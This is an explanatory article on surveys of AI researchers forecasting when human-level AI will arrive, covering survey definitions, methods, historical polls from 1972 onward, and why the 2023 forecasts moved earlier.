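# Surveys of AI Researchers on When Human-Level AI Will Arrive

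## What do these surveys ask, and whom do they ask?

In surveys on human-level AI, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimate how soon machines will be able to do everything that human workers can do. Researchers have answered such surveys since the 1970s, in small numbers at first and by the hundreds or thousands since 2016. They give their answers as years and probabilities. News reports often reduce the results to a single date, which readers can understand only if they know the question it answers.

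The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The most detailed description of its method is in an October 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They consider AI researchers worth asking because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, but they concede that experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting.

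### Two definitions of human-level AI

The ESPAI describes human-level AI in two ways and shows each respondent one of them. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do "every task" better than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. The survey tells respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

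Both definitions are strict. A machine that cleans as well as a human cleaner but costs ten times the wages does not count, and neither does one that needs a person's help. Because the definitions use the words "every" and "any", the dates depend on the work that is hardest to automate. If AI outdoes people at all work except wiring old houses, neither HLMI nor FAOL has arrived. AI could therefore transform an economy well before either date, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating transformative AI and general AI as the same event.

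A further instruction reads "Think feasibility, not adoption." If machines could do everything a surgeon does at lower cost in 2045, but hospitals and regulators did not accept them until 2070, the surgeon's job would count as automatable in 2045. A forecast of FAOL is therefore about what technology can do, and doesn't predict when people would lose their jobs. The questionnaire uses a separate test for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. These count as feasible if a leading laboratory with ample resources could get AI to do them within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

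The HLMI question also has a condition that the FAOL question lacks. Respondents must assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher might give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if science continues, but also see a 20% chance that war or another disaster will stop research early enough to rule that out. Her overall probability would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, but she should answer 50%. The wording does not make clear whether a deliberate slowdown, by law or treaty, would count as a negative disruption, so two people with identical beliefs could give different answers.

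Other surveys ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser name for AI with broadly human-level ability, and each needs its own definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an overview of forecasting methods, groups the HLMI surveys with others as surveys of AGI-related milestones. Surveys that use the same term can still define it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already asked about "high-level machine intelligence" in a survey of 2012 and 2013. Baobao Zhang and colleagues kept the term for a survey in 2019 but reworded the definition. Because of that rewording, AI Impacts judged in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that much of Zhang's data was not directly comparable with its own.

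### A forecast as a curve

For each milestone, an ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A researcher answering in 2023 might put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 10 years, 50% within 25 years and 90% within 60 years. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, her answers are points at 2033, 2048 and 2083. A rising line through them is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. If T is the unknown year of arrival, the curve is

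F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

A CDF can never fall, since anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. Some respondents entered probabilities that fell over time, and Grace and colleagues discarded those answers. The rise between two years is the probability of arrival in that interval. For this researcher, F(2048) − F(2033) = 40%. The curve can level off below 100% if she thinks human-level AI may never arrive.

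The median of the forecast is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, when arrival by that year is as likely as not. It need not be the single most likely year. Our researcher puts half of her probability after 2048 and a tenth of it after 2083, so an arrival in 2040 or in 2070 would be consistent with her forecast. Two people can also share a median but differ greatly in how certain they are. Someone who puts the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 2045, 2048 and 2051 has placed 80% of the probability within six years, whereas our researcher has spread the same 80% over half a century.

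In this literature, "median" also means the middle answer when many people's answers are listed in order. If five people put the 50% point at 10, 15, 20, 40 and 300 years away, the median answer is 20 years and the mean is 77. Extreme answers can make the mean useless. Some respondents in 2023 wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues coded as 100 million years, and one such answer among a thousand adds 100,000 years to the mean.

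The best-known result of the 2023 survey is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the probabilities for each year across all the curves, and found the year when the average crossed 50%. This aggregate forecast need not match any individual's forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the result as a median estimate, which misleadingly suggests that a typical researcher named 2047.

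Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same data and advises against reporting the 50% year on its own. He prefers to give the years for 20% and 80%, which are 2031 and 2110 on the published HLMI curve. "Experts expect it in 2047" is therefore a poor paraphrase, because the forecast leaves a one-in-five chance that HLMI arrives by 2031 and the same chance that it has not arrived by 2110.

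### One respondent's path through the 2023 survey

Researchers qualified for the survey if they had published a paper in 2022 in one of six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR; the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI; and the journal JMLR. The organisers collected about 21,800 names and emailed all 20,066 people whose addresses they could find.

Researchers received an announcement in early October 2023 and an invitation on October 15. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views on the dangers of AI would have less reason to opt in or out. Recipients could still learn more, because the email named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. It also offered them $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*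 (2023), the organisers first tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003 people, offered money to one of them, and extended the offer to everyone after comparing the response rates. They sent several reminders before the survey closed on October 24. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes.

Software randomly chooses which questions each respondent sees. Half of the respondents get fixed-probabilities questions, which ask in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half get fixed-years questions, which ask how likely HLMI is to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. To avoid confusion, each respondent gets the same form for every question about timing. The fixed years for all other milestones are 10, 20 and 50. The 40 in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

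Either form yields three points on a CDF, and a person with settled beliefs should give points on the same curve both ways. In practice, the fixed-years form produces later dates. This is a framing effect, in which asking the same question in a different form changes the answers. Respondents type their numbers into plain text boxes and, as Adamczewski points out, never see the curve that analysts later fit to their answers, so they can't object to its shape.

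Respondents are also randomly assigned to answer about either HLMI or FAOL. Most get HLMI; after removing unusable answers, Grace and colleagues had 1,714 responses on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Respondents in the HLMI group read the definition and the condition about science, then give their three answers. Those in the FAOL group first estimate when four particular jobs will become fully automatable (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Next, they name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimate when that will happen. They then answer the question about all occupations together, having just thought about a job they expect to be especially hard to automate.

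Our researcher also predicts when AI will be able to do four tasks drawn from a list of 39. The tasks range from mundane to very hard, and include assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, building a website that handles payments, writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. People can check these narrower predictions within a few years, which is rarely possible for predictions about HLMI. She also answers a separate set of questions about her own area of AI, including how much of the distance to human-level performance it has covered since she started working in it.

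The rest of the questionnaire deals with consequences. All respondents are asked to assume that HLMI will eventually exist and to judge its long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also get one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About half rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, including misinformation, worsening inequality and authoritarian control. Smaller groups are asked whether AI that does research could cause an explosive acceleration of technology, what traits AI systems will have in 2043, or what pace of progress would make them most optimistic. The questionnaire ends with questions about the respondents.

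### Why most questions reach only some respondents

The survey had 2,778 respondents but collected only about 250 estimates for each task. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the organisers deliberately send most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Putting every question to everyone would make the questionnaire far longer, and busy researchers would be more likely to give up on it. The low counts are not due to people skipping questions, since on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

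Respondents are assigned questions at random, so each subgroup resembles the whole body of respondents apart from random variation. But an estimate for a single task is less precise than an answer to a question that went to everybody, because fewer people answered it. By the usual formula for sampling error, a percentage near 50 has a margin of about 6 points either way with 250 answers, and about 2 points with 2,700. These margins do not measure how well the respondents can forecast.

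Random assignment also makes it possible to test how wording affects answers. If two randomly chosen groups answer differently worded questions and give very different dates, the difference must come from the questions or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. But each respondent sees only one version. Although the groups' answers differed in the 2023 round, nobody gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether any individual would have noticed or defended a gap between the two dates. The organisers also checked the wording by sitting with test respondents as they took the survey and explained aloud what they thought each question meant.

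### The main surveys since 2016

A survey's sampling frame is the group of people its organisers try to reach. The ESPAI uses a list of authors who published at chosen venues. Anyone can see the rule for inclusion, but the list leaves out people who build AI systems and do not publish at those venues. The venues have also changed between rounds. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the authors because another survey was using the other half.

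The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Many of its questions are narrower than HLMI. For example, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the spring of 2026, includes a question about the year in which an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

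| Year | Organiser | Population | Respondents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts and collaborators (ESPAI) | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | HLMI, FAOL, jobs, tasks, consequences |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | HLMI with a reworded definition, consequences |
| 2022 | AI Impacts (ESPAI) | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | As in 2016, plus human extinction |
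| 2023 | AI Impacts (ESPAI) | 2022 authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | As in 2022, plus seven new tasks and the traits of future AI |
| 2024 | AI Impacts (ESPAI) | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | Pace of progress, nature and impacts of advanced AI |
| Since 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Standing panel | AI's capabilities, adoption and effects |

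## What did experts predict before 2016?

Polls on human-level AI before 2016 were small and often surveyed only people at a single conference. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists twelve. In the seven where respondents gave probabilities, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the polls drew on overlapping groups of people and defined human-level AI in different ways.

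### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University, ran the earliest known poll. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) traces his questionnaire to a meeting of ten men at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. Michie handed out one copy for the first day and another for the last. He asked participants to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, how long it would take to develop machines with roughly adult human intelligence. He then put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence.

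In the results that Müller and Bostrom reprint, nobody chose five years, 1 chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are more likely to be counts of people, with five of the 67 not answering. On that reading, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022, and 40% expected a longer wait. AI Impacts points out that this result does not fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. Still, 18 of the 62 expected human-level AI by 1992.

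*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) asked AI experts about narrower achievements, namely when particular products would exist as prototypes and when they would go on sale. These questions resemble the ESPAI's questions about individual tasks.

### The AI@50 vote and other polls of the 2000s

In the next poll on AI Impacts' list, from 2005, William Bainbridge questioned 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, few of whom worked in AI. Their median prediction for when machines would be "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085.

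In July 2006, Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference to mark fifty years since the summer project that launched AI. The audience included all the surviving participants of the 1956 project, other prominent researchers and several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students. They voted on multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the results, but Müller, who had taken part, and Bostrom later obtained them. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 23 chose a date within 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years, and 50 chose "never".

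No later poll of experts produced so many refusals to give any date. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two explanations from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably students, and some may have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness. Another vote that day supports the second explanation. Only 15 of 110 voters answered "never" when asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

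Bruce Klein, an entrepreneur with a strong interest in AGI, collected far more answers in 2007. His online poll had one question, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and 888 people responded. The median fell between 2030 and 2050. Little is known about the respondents except that they were Klein's acquaintances, so the large number of responses does little to make the poll a better measure of expert opinion.

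### Polls at conferences on general AI

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who want to build AGI. According to their summary for a general audience, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (being mistaken for a person in conversation), solving problems as well as a third grader (about nine years old), doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans altogether.

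According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median 50% date was 2030 for third-grade work and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. Respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Respondents moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding, although some questionnaires mistakenly said $1 billion because of a typing error.

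Two years later, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled attendees of the Winter Intelligence conference, organised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It received 35 answers, a response rate of about 41%. It defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Of the respondents who gave a 50% date, a quarter put it at 2040 or earlier and a quarter at 2080 or later. Two people's answers implied that human-level machine intelligence would never arrive.

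Respondents to that questionnaire also gave IBM's Watson computer a median 64.5% chance of beating the human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and it won within weeks. One correct forecast of this kind is no evidence of skill at forecasting forty years ahead. Sandberg and Bostrom called their respondents an "already self-selected group" and advised readers to take the results with a large grain of salt.

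A second poll from 2011 produced much earlier dates. According to the online *Timeline of AI timelines*, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel surveyed 60 people at that year's AGI conference, and nearly half expected AGI before 2030.

### Hanson's question about the past

From 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, asked experts with about twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time. He reasoned that they would know more about the progress they had seen than about the future. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* lists the answers he gathered at talks and meetings up to 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that in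 his field, solving constraint problems, machines had already been better than people twenty years earlier.

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps up the same speed, the time remaining is

20/f − 20 years.

An answer of 10% therefore implies another 180 years, and 5% implies 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), Asya Bergal applied this calculation to about fifteen of the answers he had collected and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

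The result depends heavily on who answers. When the ESPAI asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, the same calculation gave 36 years. Part of the difference comes from experience, since the eight people in that survey who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield gave answers implying 142 years. The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, but two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said it was accelerating. Henry Kautz told Hanson in 2016 that language research had covered only 10% of the distance but had sped up noticeably in the previous five years. Progress became much faster with the large language models that followed, so extrapolating in a straight line from the 1990s and 2000s gave poor predictions for that subfield.

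### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The most ambitious of the early surveys was Müller and Bostrom's. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they wrote to four groups, chosen partly for their different outlooks:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many were sceptical of claims that AI would advance easily.
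- **AGI:** people who had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and the other on its impacts and risks. Most did technical work.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

A system counted as high-level machine intelligence if it could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were told to assume that science would continue uninterrupted, a condition the ESPAI later kept. For probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". The short questionnaire also covered promising research approaches and the consequences of machines far more capable than people. The table gives the median year for each probability.

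| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom summarise these results as a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2040 to 2050 range describes the groups better than the pooled median of 2040. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, which made the pooled median earlier, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Somewhat fewer than 170 people answered, because anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted in both.

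The 90% date needs more caution because Müller and Bostrom left the 28 respondents (16.5%) who ticked "never" out of the median. Counting them as later than any year would probably push the date beyond 2075. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date, so leaving them out makes little difference.

### How much did interest in AGI matter?

AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to predict early dates. People who think a goal is within reach are more likely to work on it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers' work is also the closest to human-level AI, so they may know the most about it.

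Müller and Bostrom's data allow a rough comparison between the AGI group and the most-cited authors, who answered the same questions within months of each other. The AGI group's 50% date was 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' 2050. The gaps at 10% and 90% were only two and five years. The difference is easy to miss because the AI Impacts list mistakenly gives the pooled medians in the row for the most-cited authors.

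The two groups disagreed much more about how to reach human-level AI. When asked which research approaches might contribute most, 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors included whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software.

The ten-year gap between medians is also hard to interpret because one group has only 29 members. Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed that people typically round such dates to the decade, and 2040 and 2050 are just one rounding step apart. The comparison suggests that interest in AGI brings forecasts forward by years rather than many decades, but it cannot give a reliable figure.

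The most-cited authors who responded were also self-selected, since 71 of the 100 did not reply. The invitation named Bostrom and the title of his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, so recipients could guess what the survey was about. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If others declined for the same reason, the median dates are too early.

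To check whether non-respondents expected later dates, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 of them from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from TOP100 gave earlier 50% dates than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI gave a date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers were unlikely to reveal one.

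### One label, several milestones

The AGI-09 poll shows how much the predicted date depends on the definition of human-level AI. The same 21 people put third-grade ability at 2030 and Nobel-quality research at 2045, and this 15-year difference is larger than the gap between the AGI group and the most-cited authors. Some respondents also asked what "passing the Turing test" meant, and the organisers told them to think of a one-hour conversation instead of a five-minute one, which a simple chatbot might pass using tricks.

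In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, about half of whom worked on AGI. He asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. That standard leaves out skills such as cooking a meal or comforting a patient. The median date by which respondents gave such AI a 50% chance was 2035, the earliest on the AI Impacts list. The narrower definition and the choice of people could each explain the early date, and the data don't separate their effects.

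Müller and Bostrom later admitted that "most human professions" in their definition could mean either more than half of all professions or the professions in which most people work. The definition also sets no limit on cost. A machine that did 60% of all professions as well as an average worker, and cost ten times the worker's wages, would qualify under Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of the ESPAI's.

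These differences make the polls unsuitable for tracking opinion over time. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within about 39 years in Sandberg and Bostrom's poll and within 28 years in Müller and Bostrom's a year or two later, but the two polls had different respondents and asked different questions. Agreement between the polls is no more informative, because some people probably answered more than once. Müller and Bostrom noted a large overlap between the people at AGI-09 and those at the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference.

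### What the 2016 survey changed

The first ESPAI, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), addressed several of these problems. The researchers wrote to everyone who published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML in 2015, whether or not they had shown an interest in AGI. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 responded, twice as many as in Müller and Bostrom's four groups together. The response rate of 21% was well below the AGI group's 65%, but a high response rate among people who share an interest is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

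To limit self-selection, Grace and colleagues left the subject out of the invitation and kept the survey to about 12 minutes. They also replaced the appeal to a few non-respondents with a comparison between respondents and 399 authors who had not answered. Using public sources, they compared the two groups' citation counts, seniority, gender and country of origin, and found only small differences. This rules out a large bias connected with those traits, but it does not show whether non-respondents held different views about AI.

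The 2016 survey also used a stricter definition, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, rather than carry out most professions as well as a typical human. This removed the uncertainty about "most" but made comparison with the earlier polls harder. Grace and colleagues note that, other things being equal, respondents should give earlier dates for a less demanding milestone. The earlier surveys that produced 10%, 50% and 90% dates had also relied on fixed-probabilities questions, whereas the 2016 survey gave half its respondents the fixed-years form, which produces later dates. A later forecast in 2016 would therefore not prove that researchers had become more pessimistic.

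## How have forecasts in the largest survey series changed since 2016?

Between 2016 and 2023, the year by which AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2047. Almost all of the change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. According to AI Impacts, the organisers have asked almost identical questions in every round, apart from a few additions and small edits to keep task descriptions accurate. The change therefore can't come from a new definition of human-level AI, as it could in the earlier polls, but it could come from new respondents. Each of the first three rounds went to people who had published in the previous year, so the series samples a changing field rather than following the same individuals.

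### The dates from 2016 to 2023

Grace and colleagues give the following 50% dates for the first three rounds. They read each one from a curve that averages the respondents' forecasts.

| Round | Answers collected | Venues | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
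| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier. The FAOL date moved 28 years later by 2022 and then 48 years earlier, which left it 20 years earlier than in 2016. In every round, the FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date, although the two definitions describe nearly the same achievement.

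Between 2016 and 2023, the 10% dates moved slightly later, while the 50% dates moved much earlier. In 2016, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2036. The 10% date for HLMI was 2029 in the next round and 2027 in 2023. The 10% date for FAOL was 2037 in 2023.

Other figures from the same surveys are in circulation, and using them can distort these comparisons. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's HLMI date as 2059, but Grace and colleagues later changed it to 2060 after improving their code and data cleaning. The change from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey is the same size as that correction, so it isn't good evidence that forecasts shifted.

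For 2016, Grace and colleagues also list the medians of individual answers about FAOL, which were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 2136 date comes from the averaged curve instead. Counting 100 years from 2016 gives 2116, which is also the date on the averaged curve for 2023. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that the forecast had not changed.

### Calendar dates and years remaining

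A forecast date can stay the same while the event gets closer. The number of years remaining is the forecast date minus the year of the survey. For a 50% chance of HLMI, this gives:

- 2016: 2061 − 2016 = 45 years
- 2022: 2060 − 2022 = 38 years
- 2023: 2047 − 2023 = 24 years

Grace and colleagues give 37 years for 2022, presumably because they subtracted before rounding. Between any two rounds,

change in years remaining = change in forecast date − years elapsed.

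Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the expected time remaining until human-level AI fell by 7 years. Six of those years were time that had passed between the surveys, and the forecast date moved only one year earlier. From 2022 to 2023, the expected time remaining fell by another 14 years, mostly because researchers' forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060, so the years remaining fell from 45 to 38, about as fast as the calendar advanced. This counts against the complaint that human-level AI always stays the same distance away. The forecast for FAOL did recede over the same period. Its date moved 28 years later, which raised the years remaining from 120 to 142, but they then fell to 93 in the 2023 survey.

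The wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from nine years in the 2016 survey to seven in 2022 and four in 2023, even though the forecast calendar date was later in 2023 than in 2016. Between 2016 and 2023, the waits for a 10% chance and a 50% chance both shrank by about half.

### Why the HLMI date stood still until 2022

The HLMI date held steady over the six years from 2016, but researchers' other forecasts changed, mostly to later dates. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Respondents also gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for automating the work of AI researchers.

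Researchers had also become a little less likely to report that progress was speeding up. The survey asks whether the second half of a respondent's time in a subfield brought more progress than the first half. In 2016, 67% said it had and 10% said the first half had brought more. By 2022 those shares were 56% and 18%. Most respondents still saw acceleration, but that view had not become more common, so it would not have moved the HLMI date earlier.

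Even an unchanged date involves a small amount of updating. Suppose that a researcher in 2016 had given HLMI a 6% chance of arriving by 2022. When it fails to arrive, she has to spread her full probability over the later years, so her new curve is

F_new(t) = (F(t) − 0.06) / 0.94.

If a researcher had learned only that HLMI had not arrived, her updated forecast would reach 50% in the year when her old one reached 53%. The 2016 forecast rose by about one percentage point a year between its 10% and 50% dates, so her 50% date should have moved back about three years, from 2061 to about 2064. The later survey's date was 2060, which suggests that news about progress moved forecasts slightly earlier. But a difference of four years is small for surveys of 352 and 738 people, who were divided between two milestones and two forms of question.

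AI Impacts ran no round of the survey between 2016 and 2022, so forecasts could have moved one way and then back without the series showing it.

The FAOL date moved by 28 years in the same period, but that change is based on few answers. In 2023, only 774 of the 2,778 respondents gave usable forecasts for FAOL. If the share was similar in 2016, that survey's FAOL date came from about a hundred people.

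### Was the drop in 2023 a matter of chance?

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August 2022, and the 2023 survey began fourteen months later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google launched Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Thousands of people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union began to consider regulation. The most obvious explanation for the change in forecasts is that researchers saw what the new systems could do, but chance or a different group of respondents might also explain it.

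Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference between the two rounds. They used Yuen's test, which removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers from each group and compares the averages of the rest, so that the few people who answered "never" don't distort the comparison. For HLMI, the test gave p = .0001, meaning that if researchers' views had not changed, random sampling would produce a difference at least this large in about 1 of 10,000 samples. For FAOL, it gave p = .0052, or about 1 in 200.

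Both tests cover only the respondents who got fixed-probabilities questions and so named the 50% year themselves. The other respondents got fixed-years questions, which produce later dates, but their forecasts also moved earlier. In 2023, their answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away. The 2022 figure for both groups combined was 37 years, and the fixed-years group's own figure must have been higher, because the combined figure included the earlier dates from the fixed-probabilities group. The fixed-years group's expected wait therefore fell by more than three years.

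In the published graph, the band of uncertainty around the 2023 curve is much narrower than the one around the 2022 curve. Grace and colleagues attribute this entirely to the larger sample, which let them estimate the average forecast more precisely. Individual forecasts remained as scattered as before, so the narrower band does not show growing agreement.

### Did the new venues change the result?

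In 2023 the organisers added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. If authors at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner, the average could have fallen without any researcher changing their mind. In that case, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample should still have given dates near 2060.

Grace and colleagues looked for such a split and found none. They report in their preprint that, where they checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS or ICML held "very similar" opinions to the full sample. In the later journal article, they report the same finding for a direct comparison between the four new venues and the two original ones. This is good evidence that the new venues did not cause most of the drop. "Very similar" still leaves room for a difference of a year or two, so the change among NeurIPS and ICML authors alone may not have been exactly 13 years.

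The background of respondents could also have changed within each venue. The largest such difference reported in the preprint is between regions. People who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if the sample had changed from containing nobody educated in Asia to containing only people educated there, this difference would have moved the average by 11 years, not 13.

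Turnover among authors is an equally weak explanation. The six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys were long enough for many students to enter the field and many older researchers to leave it, yet the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, so one more year of turnover is unlikely to have shifted it by 13 years.

### How much did researchers change their minds?

With those explanations largely ruled out, most of the drop must reflect a real change of opinion among AI researchers. Other answers support this. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for all four named jobs moved earlier, as did those for 21 of the 32 tasks in both rounds.

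Respondents also estimated how far each subfield had come towards human-level performance, without being asked for a date. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 36 more years in 2016 and 19 in 2023. This wait fell by nearly half, as did the wait for HLMI.

The change was uneven, however. Forecasts for the 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. One reason is that researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for a large shift. But the shift was also smaller in proportion, since the expected wait for HLMI fell by more than a third, from 38 years to 24. Researchers apparently revised their views about AI as a whole more than their views about specific tasks such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO. The new chatbots' ability to handle many unrelated tasks may explain this, though the survey did not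 ask respondents for their reasons.

The share of respondents who saw faster progress in the second half of their time in their subfield rose only from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, still below the 67% of 2016. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their subfield for five years, and so was comparing roughly the last two and a half years with the two and a half before. The share would probably have risen more if the systems released after the 2022 survey had convinced researchers that their own subfields were accelerating sharply.

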